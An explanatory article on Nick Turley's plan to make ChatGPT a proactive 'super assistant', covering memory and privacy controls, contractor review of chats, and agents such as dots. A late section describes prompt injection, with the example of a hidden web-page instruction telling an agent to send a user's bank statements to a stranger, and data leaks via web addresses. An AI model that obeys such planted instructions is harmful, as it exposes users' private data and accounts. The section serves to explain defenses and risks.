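# Nick Turley's plan to turn ChatGPT into a proactive personal assistant

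## Nick Turley and the idea of a super assistant

Nick Turley, a product manager, ran OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 until May 2026. ChatGPT began as a research demo and had 700 million weekly users by August 2025. Turley considered the chatbot unfinished, and says the aim from the start was to build a "super assistant", an AI that knows its user and helps with any task that a capable person with a computer could do.

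A plain chatbot only answers messages. If a user asks about trains to Lyon, it lists them. Memory is information the system keeps about a user and uses in later conversations. If the user mentioned a bicycle last month, the system can leave out trains that don't take bicycles. An agent carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. It could open the railway's website and buy the ticket. A proactive system starts work or sends a message without a new request. It might write to the user about a strike the evening before the trip.

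### A prototype that stayed

Turley joined OpenAI in 2022 after product jobs at Dropbox, a file-storage company, and Instacart, a grocery-delivery company. OpenAI was still mainly a research lab, and he did not know what he would do there. He told Rachitsky that his first task was something like fixing the blinds. They were speaking in *Nick Turley*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast recorded in August 2025, the day before OpenAI released its GPT-5 model.

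His real work began with the company's developer product, which outside programmers used to build apps on OpenAI's models. Every change to a model broke somebody's app, and feedback from the apps' users reached OpenAI only through the developers. Around the time GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI decided to make something for consumers and organized a hackathon, a short, informal building session for volunteers. Turley recalled that everyone's idea was some version of a super assistant.

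The volunteers first tried narrower products, including a bot that joined meetings and a coding tool. Each time, testers wanted to use the product for something else. After a couple of months the group ran out of patience, and Turley announced that they would ship something open-ended in ten days to learn what people would do with it. They released it just before the holidays, planning to look at the data when they came back and then wind it down. It was called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until the night before the release. The first version did not save past conversations. Turley remembered first thinking that the dashboard was broken, then that the craze would die down, and then not understanding why people kept coming back.

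Turley gave a shorter version the following week in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. When Heath asked why ChatGPT's form had changed so little, Turley answered that it was "supposed to be a throwaway prototype for a much broader product", but then it took off and the team got sidetracked.

Turley told this origin story almost three years later, when he had a reason to present the chatbot as the first step in something larger. The code base is still named SA Server, after the hackathon project, which supports his account. He also doesn't claim foresight, since nobody in the story expects ChatGPT to succeed.

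Turley had doubts about the term. He told Rachitsky that "assistant" suggested something too much like a person, and that most people can't relate to having one unless they are managers in Silicon Valley. He instead described an "entity" that would have more ways to act than ChatGPT did at the time and would already understand a user's overall goals, so the user would not have to explain each problem in detail. It would also get to know the user over months, because Turley thought general intelligence alone was not enough. He said that he was a general intelligence himself, but would still not be much use if he turned up as Rachitsky's intern.

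### MS-DOS before Windows

Turley told Rachitsky that ChatGPT "feels a little bit like MS-DOS" and that OpenAI had not yet built the equivalent of Windows. MS-DOS was Microsoft's operating system of the 1980s. Users typed commands on a nearly blank screen, and newcomers had no way of guessing the commands. Windows showed the options as icons and menus.

The comparison is about how people find out what a product can do. ChatGPT's text box accepts almost any request but gives users little idea of what to ask. Users had been sharing ideas with each other online, much as owners of the Instant Pot, a pressure cooker, share recipes. Turley read through TikTok comment threads that held, by his estimate, about 2,000 uses for ChatGPT, many of them new to him. He did not want to depend on users to do this forever, and he thought that adding suggested opening questions to the box would not address the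 larger problem. When Rachitsky asked what the Windows version would look like, Turley said he would let him know when they figured it out.

The second obstacle, which a better screen would not remove, was that delegation is unnatural for most people, as Turley told both interviewers. Managers learn to pick out which parts of a day's work someone else could do, but most users have never had to, and they need time to work out their own goals before they can hand anything over. An assistant that offered help unasked would be one way to address this, and OpenAI took that approach in September 2026 with dots, its always-on agents.

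"Natural language is here to stay", Turley told Rachitsky, but turn-by-turn chat was merely the simplest thing to ship in 2022, and he was baffled by how many companies had copied it. He told Heath that using natural language with software felt like "the user experience to end them all", because it is how people already communicate. The software can respond with more than conversation, however. An early step was Canvas, a ChatGPT feature in which the user and the AI work on the same document. GPT-5 had become good at writing user interfaces, so a request for data analysis might produce a spreadsheet, and a request for help with a trip might produce a small web app where friends could plan it together. Using all software through a chatbot struck Turley as almost dystopian, and he liked Figma and Google Docs, which are not chatbots.

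These views are not fully consistent. Turley disliked the assistant analogy partly because it makes users feel that they are talking to a person. But he also told Heath that the "North Star" for voice and video was being able to talk to ChatGPT like a human, including interruptions and nods, and he compared picking one of its personalities to choosing a friend. In the internal paper he had written some months earlier, he described ChatGPT in even more human terms.

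### The strategy paper of late 2024

That paper, "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", set out plans for the first half of 2025. It became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Much of it is redacted, and the best-known passages are the ones that news outlets quoted. Turley told Heath, "I did write that document, so those words come from me."

The Verge's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be a 'super assistant'* reported that the paper's stated ambition was an "AI super assistant that deeply understands you and is your interface to the internet". It would help with "any task that a smart, trustworthy, emotionally intelligent person with a computer could do". Turley used nearly the same phrase with Rachitsky in August 2025, but said "empathetic" instead of the longer description.

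9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* printed the definition at length. A super assistant is an "entity" because it is personal to its user and available wherever the user goes: the ChatGPT website and apps, the phone, email, or other companies' products such as Apple's Siri. It has "T-shaped" skills, a management term for people who know a little about many things and a great deal about one. The broad skills cover tedious everyday work, such as finding a home, contacting a lawyer, joining a gym, buying gifts, managing calendars and sending emails. The deep skills are for tasks "that most people find impossible (starting with coding)". In the public version, the sentence about these deep skills reads "The deep part is about [REDACTED]".

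The quoted passages clearly describe an assistant that remembers and acts. Initiative is harder to find. Keeping track of someone's to-do list comes close, but none of the passages describes an assistant that starts work without a request. This absence may mean little, because so much of the text is blacked out.

Turley gave technical reasons for the timing. The paper described OpenAI's new reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as "finally smart enough to reliably perform agentic tasks". "Computer use", which lets a model operate a screen as a person would, gave them more ways to act. Models could also handle images and sound as well as text. They could generate an interface to suit the task, the same idea Turley later described to Heath.

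To make ChatGPT the user's interface to the internet, OpenAI also needed a search index, which it lacked. A search index is the stored catalogue of web pages that a search engine consults. The Decoder, a German AI news site unrelated to the podcast, quotes the paper in *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* as calling for an index and "the ability to take actions on the web". The paper does not call the product a search engine, a browser or an operating system, and instead says, "It's just ChatGPT."

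Its list of competitors follows from that ambition. The near-term rivals were other chatbots, namely Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. In what the paper calls the "broader game", they were search engines, browsers and "even interactions with real people". The Decoder took its headline from the last phrase, which could cover asking ChatGPT about a lease instead of calling a lawyer. The everyday chores in the definition suggest that this is at least part of what Turley had in mind. The phrase could also cover confiding in ChatGPT instead of a friend, but the quoted text does not show how broadly it was meant.

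The paper calls another rival, whose name is blacked out, especially threatening because it could build AI into its products without endangering its existing business, a risk Google might face. The Decoder guessed that this rival was Elon Musk's Grok, but Meta would fit the description about as well.

Turley listed OpenAI's advantages, including a fast-growing product, a lead in research and computing power, and freedom from advertising. He planned two "moats", or defenses against competitors, though the methods for building them are redacted. The plan was to increase use in the first half of the year and test new ways to make money in the second. The paper also argued that users of iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers should be able to make ChatGPT their default assistant, and that Google, Apple and Microsoft should open their search indexes to rival AI products.

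The Decoder described this as a plan to turn ChatGPT into a super assistant by mid-2025. The Verge quotes more modest wording, in which OpenAI would "start evolving" ChatGPT into one in the first half of that year.

### The testimony of April 2025

On April 22, 2025, Turley testified in the Google case. Judge Amit Mehta had already ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in online search, and the court was considering what to do about it. The Justice Department wanted to make Google share search data with competitors, and Turley supported the proposal.

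Under oath, Turley described the super assistant as aspirational for now and said that he did not use the term publicly, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025). By August, after the paper had come out, he was using it freely on podcasts. He gave the small example of an assistant finding a pair of shoes that a user might like, based on what it knew about that user. The hard part was search, which ChatGPT needed to check facts and to know about recent events. Turley said that OpenAI's outside search supplier was far worse than Google, which had turned down a request for access. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), a summary of the evidence by one side in the case, dates that request to 2024. When Mehta asked how long OpenAI would need to build a real competitor to search if it got Google's data,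 Turley suggested five years, with caveats, and said, "I've consistently underestimated how hard this problem is."

Google's lawyer questioned Turley about the strategy paper, in particular the line that ChatGPT had "what we need to win". Turley replied that he had written it to inspire his team in the face of large obstacles. He had reason to sound confident when writing for his own staff, and reason to stress in court how badly OpenAI needed a remedy, since the company stood to gain from one. His testimony is probably the better guide to timing, since even in the paper he promised only a start. But the word "aspirational" doesn't mean that OpenAI wasn't serious. 9to5Mac pointed out that the company had already released two of the pieces, memory across chats and an agent called Operator that could use websites.

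Turley also said that OpenAI would be interested in Google's Chrome browser if the court forced a sale. Vasant (2025) reported this under the headline *OpenAI would buy divested Chrome browser, executive says in US DOJ-Google trial*. In August, Turley complained to Heath that the press had taken this "horribly out of context" and that he had said only that many parties, including OpenAI, would consider buying Chrome. In the same answer, he still maintained that ChatGPT would have to do more and more of what a browser does.

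In his September 2025 ruling on remedies, Mehta also alluded to AI companies' hopes for a "super assistant" that could help with any task, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*.

### The reorganisation of May 2026

Turley stopped running ChatGPT in May 2026, when OpenAI's co-founder and president, Greg Brockman, took over product strategy and merged the product teams. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, citing Wired, reported that Turley would move to the enterprise division. Thibault Sottiaux, who had run the coding product Codex, took over the core product, with plans for a "super app" combining Codex, ChatGPT and OpenAI's browser, Atlas. Ashley Alexander took over consumer products. Brockman had been standing in for Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of deploying OpenAI's technology,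 who was on medical leave. OpenAI expected Simo to return, but Simo left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026).

Turley's role since then is unclear. In June 2026 the Financial Times quoted Alex Embiricos, not Turley, as OpenAI's head of enterprise product, in an article that Siegler discusses in *Chat is dead*. AI Engineer's conference biography, *Alexander Embiricos*, gives him the same title. Turley may have held a broader post above Embiricos, held a different post, or left OpenAI.

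OpenAI kept the goal after the change of leadership. Sottiaux told the Financial Times that the company was building toward "your own personal agent", able to help with everything in a user's life, at home or at work, and reachable by phone, on a computer or by voice in the car. That is very close to the "entity" in the 2024 paper. However, OpenAI introduced dots four months after Turley had moved to the enterprise side, so the similarity does not make the later products his.

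## Memory and privacy

Turley argued on OpenAI's podcast that an assistant has to know its user, a month before he compared himself to a new intern in conversation with Rachitsky. OpenAI (2025) released the episode, *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI*, on July 1, with Turley and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, as guests.

The host, Andrew Mayne, asked what ChatGPT would be like in two or three years, when it knew far more about him. Chen, who answered first, said that memory was one of the most requested features. He compared it to having a personal assistant, or to any relationship with a person, where the relationship grows richer and you get more help as the other person learns more about you.

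Turley agreed, but he talked about usefulness rather than closeness. Even real-world intelligences, he said, "are not particularly useful on their first day". He expected ChatGPT or something like it to become people's "most valuable account by far" within a year or two because it would know so much about them, so he thought people needed a way to talk to it "off the record". OpenAI had put temporary chat, which keeps a conversation out of memory, on the home screen.

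By August Turley was comparing the choice of a personality to choosing a friend, and he told Heath that "you actually co-evolve together over time". A user would start from a preset personality and then shape it through settings and ordinary use. He was talking about personalization in general, but a product can't adapt to someone over months without keeping some record of them. The comparison is also rather generous to ChatGPT, since friends learn about each other and here nearly all the personal information comes from the user.

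### How a remembered detail reaches the model

The language model behind ChatGPT is the same for everyone who selects it. Its information about a particular user comes only from text that the software supplies with the new message. The memory system gathers and stores this text, then selects what to supply.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, was a list of "saved memories". If a user wrote "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", ChatGPT added the trip to the list and could use it in later conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the mid-2026 announcement of the current system, compares the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The items also became outdated, so the trip could stay on the list long after the user was home.

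On April 10, 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. The feature was at first limited to paying users and began reaching free users on June 3, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who found little official announcement beyond a tweet (Willison, 2025). OpenAI calls the method "dreaming". A background process goes through the chat history and writes down what seems useful, including passing remarks the user never asked ChatGPT to save. The 2026 version also revises its notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Without this update, a user back in California who asked for takeout would get a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore.

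According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, ChatGPT looks for relevant details from a user's history when they are likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the whole history before every reply. One of OpenAI's examples is a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash underwater. With the make of the diver's camera, housing and lights in memory, ChatGPT can name the part that fits instead of giving a long checklist of parts that have to match. It can also add remembered details to a web search, such as a user's diet when looking for restaurants.

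Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results of OpenAI's own tests. Between the 2025 and 2026 systems, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, but the 2026 system still erred in about a quarter of the cases where time had passed.

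### Email, health records and bank accounts

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined real users' memories and found that about 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, such as a note that the user is building a web app. Roughly a third held something more personal. Garimella also combined each person's memories to estimate how easily the whole profile could identify them, since details that are harmless on their own may become harmful in combination.

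Memory raises concerns beyond privacy. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, warns of a "conversational filter bubble", in which answers that keep adapting to a user's stated beliefs narrow what the user hears.

Connected apps add information that the user never typed into a chat. OpenAI says details from Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Drive may help personalize ChatGPT when memory is on. The company added credit reports from Experian on September 21, 2026, extended bank-account connections to free users in the United States on October 2, and added Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar on October 27, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

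OpenAI was more cautious about health information when it announced memory in February 2024. It said it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless a user explicitly asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). The same article shows why users might want ChatGPT to remember these details. A nurse suggested four vaccinations to a user named Wadsworth Kaplan before a trip. ChatGPT suggested a fifth, based on lab results Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

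On September 14, 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to health data. ChatGPT can now consult the data whenever it is relevant, and users who want it to ask each time have to change their settings. It still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan to someone. OpenAI's reason for the change was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen not to be asked each time. The new default does not strictly reverse the 2024 statement, which was about what ChatGPT remembers rather than what it may look up.

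### What each control leaves behind

A user can delete stored information, switch memory off or avoid it for one conversation, but none of these options removes everything. The table is based on OpenAI's pages on memory and chat retention and its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, as they stood in autumn 2026.

| User's choice | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | It disappears from the history at once, and OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days | Any separate saved memory made from it |
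| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it | The original chat, and possibly logs for up to 30 days |
| "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the subject less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI deletes what it derived from past chats within 30 days | The chats themselves and the saved memories |
| Turn off Memory | ChatGPT stops personalizing answers from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
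| Use a temporary chat | The conversation creates no memories and stays out of the history | Everything already stored; saving the chat makes it a regular one |
| Disconnect an app | ChatGPT loses access to the app | Past conversations that used its content |

A user who wants ChatGPT to forget a diagnosis has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it. They then have to look for it in other chats, uploaded files, connected apps and the memory summary, a page where users can read and correct what ChatGPT has gathered. It is still hard to be sure the diagnosis is gone, because the summary leaves some details out and the list of sources ChatGPT can provide for a personalized answer may be incomplete.

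ChatGPT may draw on earlier conversations for safety reasons in rare, high-risk situations, even with memory off or in a temporary chat. OpenAI can keep a deleted chat if it has already separated the chat from the user's account, or if security or the law requires it. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected to the newspaper's legal demand for 20 million private conversations.

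Temporary chat has also become more complicated than the mode Turley described. Since August 27, 2026, users have been able to let a temporary chat read existing memories, though by default it doesn't, and it still doesn't add new ones. The Privacy Center, which OpenAI began rolling out on September 21, explains and links to the various controls but adds no new way to delete anything.

### The shared chats that Google could find

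Turley's clearest admission about privacy concerns a feature unrelated to memory. In 2025, users who shared a ChatGPT conversation could tick a box to make it discoverable on Google. Some of the conversations in search results were intimate, and Heath suggested that users hadn't known how public they would be. OpenAI called the feature an experiment and withdrew it.

Turley told Heath that making chats searchable was a "perfectly good" idea. It would have given people facing the empty text box more examples to copy. He said one could argue that users all knew what they were doing, since they had to opt in, but also that many "might check that box by accident and their chat becomes indexed". OpenAI reconsidered and decided against it.

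Turley suggested that as ChatGPT grew, some newer users may have read the screen less closely than early users did, so OpenAI had to think more carefully about people who do things by accident. He gave no figure for how many users had ticked the box by mistake, but he accepted that a ticked box is weak evidence that someone understood what they were agreeing to. That is a problem for memory, where users face more choices than a single box and the choices are harder to follow.

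### Partitioned memory

In October 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to apps from other companies, such as Expedia and Uber, which raised the question of what those companies would learn about users. OpenAI's guidelines told developers to "gather only the minimum data required to perform the tool's function". In *OpenAI’s Nick Turley on transforming ChatGPT into an operating system*, Zeff (2025) thought it unclear what this meant in practice. Turley said that developers would have to disclose what they requested, and that OpenAI would reject apps that made unreasonable requests.

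Turley also wanted users to be able to grant access piece by piece, as Apple does when it lets people share data with an app just once. He said this might require what he called a partitioned memory, in which a user could keep conversations about health apart from those about music and let an app see only one of them. OpenAI was still thinking it through, he said, and it was a research problem as well as an engineering one. One difficulty is that some conversations, such as one about which songs help with panic attacks, belong to both subjects. He called transparency "uncompromisable", but the apps arrived before the controls, which he said would come over time. He hoped to build finer permissions over the following month.

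A year later OpenAI had added several ways to keep memories separate, but not that one. With project-only memory, chats in a project can draw on each other but on nothing outside the project, and outside chats cannot draw on them. Since August 2026 users have been able to switch this on for an existing project. Locked chats, introduced on October 20, can use regular memory, but new messages in them do not personalize other chats. From October 30, users of the phone apps could also stay signed in to two accounts, each with its own memory.

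All of these separate conversations from each other. None of the controls on OpenAI's memory page lets a user share memories about music with an app while withholding those about health. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that an app may receive relevant parts of a conversation and, if memory is on, relevant existing memories "when permitted". The software therefore determines what is relevant. Turley's version of partitioned memory does not appear to exist. OpenAI set stricter limits for its "Sign in with ChatGPT" button, released in September 2026. A product that uses it gets a name, an email address and any profile picture, but no conversations or memories unless the user separately approves more access.

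### Project Lily

Human reviewers, as well as outside developers, may see a user's information. On September 14, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. The contractors rated and criticized the replies to help OpenAI improve ChatGPT, for example by making it less prone to flattery. Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea people were reading their conversations. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers.

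The contractors did not see usernames, but they could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live. A contractor checking one answer could therefore learn details from unrelated conversations. Removing the name protects someone less when a short profile comes with the text. Garimella tried to measure this risk by joining memories together.

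OpenAI replied that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach the reviewers, using a model called Privacy Filter, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. OpenAI says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. OpenAI did not at first answer when asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but pointed to a help page after publication. Constantin argues that this matters under European law, because the EU's highest court held in September 2025 that a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them.

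OpenAI had disclosed some of its practices. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, its first announcement of the feature, stated that the company might use memories to improve its models. OpenAI's page on consumer data describes access by authorized personnel and asks people not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used". A careful reader could have worked out that someone might look at their data. But Turley had said that many users don't read closely, and the request is hard to reconcile with inviting them to connect their health records and bank accounts to ChatGPT.

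Turley had left ChatGPT four months before the reports, and his promise of transparency was about outside developers, so Project Lily does not strictly break it, though it shows how narrow the promise was. His advice about temporary chat holds up better, because OpenAI does not use those conversations to improve its models unless the user saves them. For regular chats, users can turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026), this applies only to new chats and does not withdraw earlier ones that were already eligible.

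## Acting for users and offering help unasked

Turley wanted ChatGPT to use the information it had about people to do things for them, eventually without being asked. He made this case in March 2026, two months before he left ChatGPT, in BG2Pod's podcast episode *ChatGPT* (2026), where he was interviewed by Apoorv Agrawal, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter. According to a written summary, Stellar Moments' *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026), one example was an assistant that detects that its user's flight has landed and calls a cab.

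### Why the assistant should go first

The argument for having ChatGPT take initiative grew out of Turley's view that most people don't naturally delegate. In August 2025 he expected users to learn to delegate by trying ChatGPT and watching others. He told Heath that this learning "has nothing to do with product" and just took time.

By March 2026 Turley wanted ChatGPT to do more of the work for its users. People who had not yet started using it were busier and less curious about technology than those who had. He did not expect them to figure out which tasks to give it, so ChatGPT would have to make the first suggestion.

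Offering help unasked would benefit people who have never thought of handing over a task. It would do less for someone who enjoys choosing presents or doesn't want software in their email. Turley attributed the disappointing results of an earlier agent partly to problems with trust.

### ChatGPT agent and Pulse

That earlier product was ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, 2025. It started work only when a user chose "agent mode" and described a task. The user could then schedule the task to repeat, such as producing a report every Monday. The agent had its own virtual computer with a browser and a command line, and it could read connected apps such as Gmail. Changing anything in those apps required the user to take over the browser and log in. OpenAI did not collect what the user typed while doing so.

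OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) sorted actions by risk. The agent had to ask before making a purchase. It could send an email only while the user watched, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI called the agent proactive, meaning that it chose its own tools and asked for missing details. The company expected to keep adjusting how closely users had to oversee the agent.

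The agent scored 45.5% on a test of spreadsheet editing, compared with 71.3% for people and 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel. On OpenAI's own test of office work, its output matched or beat people's in roughly half the cases. Turley told Agrawal that the product had been "slightly too early". The models weren't good enough for users to learn to trust it, and the tasks that remained, such as moving file servers to the cloud, were too niche to attract many people.

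Coding agents did much better, and by March many OpenAI engineers no longer opened their code editors. Turley said this was because code is easy to check. A programmer can run it, see where it fails and keep the parts that work, and each attempt gives OpenAI realistic tasks to train on. He hoped general agents would soon be good enough to start the same cycle. But many everyday tasks, such as booking a restaurant the guests will like, have no comparable test.

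Pulse, released in September 2025, prepared updates for users without a new request. It had little need for their permission because it only produced information. Turley considered it a first step, limited because it could not take action or connect to the user's life. While he ran ChatGPT, OpenAI released one product that acted on request and another that started work unasked, but did not fully combine the two.

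### ChatGPT Work and dots

OpenAI released ChatGPT Work in July 2026, after Turley had moved to the enterprise side. Users can ask it to make something, such as a presentation or a spreadsheet, and it can use a browser and connected apps to do so. Existing app permissions limit what it can access. According to The Decoder, it was available in the desktop app on every plan at launch, including the free one.

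On September 29, OpenAI also let events in connected apps start an automation. A user could set ChatGPT to summarize new information in a particular channel whenever it arrived, without having to ask again. This is close to initiative, but the user still decides in advance what should happen and when.

Dots, announced the same day, go further. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". A user gives a dot a goal and connects the apps it needs. The dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and keeps working between conversations on its own cloud computer. According to OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

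OpenAI sets a stricter limit on work that nobody requested. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026), citing OpenAI's help pages, explains that a dot can look through connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but its unprompted research is read-only. For example, it may find an email about a canceled flight, but it should not rebook the flight based on that research alone.

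OpenAI at first offered dots to individuals only on its Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, and left out most of Europe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people used them. From October 28, some American users could exchange text messages with their dot, and the dot could text first. On December 2, after a November trial with selected subscribers, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide.

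The December release also lets dots sign in to websites with a user's saved logins, and American subscribers can now approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses so that users can copy them in on messages, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

Dots closely resemble what Turley described in March. He had also spoken enthusiastically about OpenClaw, an agent whose creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI. OpenClaw kept track of earlier work, took actions and wrote short, natural messages, much as a dot does by text. But Samir Ahmed led the work on dots, and the resemblance is not evidence that Turley designed them.

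Ortiz described the launch as "generally positively received", which is encouraging. But the first individual users were already paying at least $100 a month for ChatGPT, so they are probably more interested in the technology than most people. The busy, less curious users Turley has in mind are a harder test, and the move to Plus is only a step toward reaching them.

### A $300 refund

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who bought a television a few weeks ago. The dot notices that the television is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI describes this in one sentence, but the dot has to get quite a lot right. The table lists what it would probably need and how it might fail.

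| Step | Stage | What the dot needs | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the purchase | Read-only | A receipt, probably in a connected email account | It finds a canceled order or misreads the model number |
| Find the lower price | Read-only | The store's current listing | The cheaper television is refurbished or comes from another seller |
| Check the policy | Read-only | The store's price-match rules | The deadline has passed, or the rules exclude this sale |
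| Ask the user | Approval | A message with the two prices and the conditions | The message omits a condition, or the user doesn't read it |
| Request the refund | Action | The order details, and perhaps the user's account with the store | It files a return instead, or sends the request twice |

This is a good answer to the delegation problem because the user only has to judge a specific offer, without having to think of the task first. Few people check the price of a television after buying it, and many wouldn't know that a store might refund the difference if the price drops.

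The example is also fairly safe. An error in the read-only stage does little harm unless the user misses it and approves the claim. Even then, a store employee may notice that the claim is invalid. Filing a return by mistake would be more of a nuisance, since the store might expect the television back. A mistaken purchase or email to the user's boss can do harm immediately and may be impossible to undo. Approval matters more in those cases because there may be nobody to catch the mistake afterward.

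### "Very reliable" and "100 percent reliable"

In a discussion of wrong answers, Turley told Heath there was a "strong discontinuity" between a very reliable product and a 100 percent reliable one. Heath had pointed out that roughly one in ten GPT-5 responses might contain a made-up claim. Turley replied that OpenAI would keep advising people to double-check answers until ChatGPT was provably more reliable than human experts in every field. Until then, he expected people to use it as a second opinion. He hoped OpenAI could drop the advice within a year but would not predict it, because he had learned to make only "eventual statements and one-quarter statements".

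The distinction matters even more for actions. A user can ignore a bad second opinion, but if an agent sends an email, the recipient may read it before the user double-checks it. Checking every action beforehand would be safer, but it would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Errors also add up over a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which have to go right, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent has about a 60% chance of completing the whole task (0.95 to the tenth power). At 99% per step, the chance rises to about 90%, so an agent that did one such task a day would still fail about three times a month. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

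The refund could easily have ten steps, perhaps seven before the user approves and three after. If the dot gets each step right 95% of the time, it would make at least one error before asking for approval in about 30% of cases. If the user caught all of those errors and stopped those requests, about 86% of the rest would go through correctly. So the approval helps a lot, but only if the user is very attentive.

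These percentages are illustrative and were not measured on dots. Real errors are often related. For example, a dot that misreads the model number will probably also find the wrong sale. Agents can also notice and correct their own mistakes, which would make the true figures better than these.

### Instructions hidden in web pages and emails

The calculation covers only honest mistakes, but attackers can also deliberately make an agent go wrong. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will treat them as the user's. AI Productivity compares this to slipping a forged memo into an assistant's inbox. For example, a page advertising a cheap television could contain invisible text telling the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to a stranger.

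The weakness is hard to remove because the agent has to read outside material to do its tasks. The dot can't find the lower price without opening web pages that someone else wrote, and the language model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text. The more information an agent can access and the more actions it can take, the more an attacker gains by misleading it. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2025 that this made ChatGPT agent riskier overall than its earlier products, and advised users to disconnect apps they didn't need for a task.

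Read-only access reduces the danger but may not eliminate it. It protects the user's accounts better than their private information because, in general, a hidden instruction can make an agent leak private text just by getting it to open a web address that contains that text.

OpenAI trains its agents to resist these attacks and monitors for them. AI Productivity reports that it also tries to limit the damage from successful attacks rather than relying on detecting every one. Approvals are part of this, since an agent misled by a hidden instruction should still have to ask before doing something serious. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace for each dot and a separate check before it acts.

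In a test OpenAI published, a safeguard called Auto-Review blocked 100% of testers' attempts to extract protected data from ChatGPT Work, according to The Decoder. This is stronger evidence than a general assurance, but it covers only the attacks those testers tried in July 2026, and real attackers will try others. The test also measured data theft, so it gives little information about how often an agent buys the wrong thing. OpenAI was more cautious about dots in December, saying that its protections against hidden instructions reduced the risk without removing it, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

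A misled dot could do more harm when it is signed in to a user's accounts. OpenAI says the model does not see the password when a dot signs in with the password manager 1Password. But the user approves the sign-in only once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. An attacker who misled the dot during that time wouldn't need the password. The planned email addresses could give attackers another way to reach a dot. Only the user can text it, but strangers may be able to email it unless OpenAI restricts who can.

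### Approvals that nobody reads

Most of these safeguards depend on a person reading an agent's request for approval and thinking about it. An agent that asks too rarely may do something the user would have stopped, but if it asks too often, people get used to clicking yes and can miss the request that matters.

The best figures come from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, asks programmers for approval before it runs certain commands. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these requests, according to Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Mods Can Approve Commands Before the Classifier Sees Them* (2026). Most of the commands may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. In a controlled study, however, human reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89%.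 If the reviewers and the automatic check made mistakes independently, using both would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to only about 90.5%.

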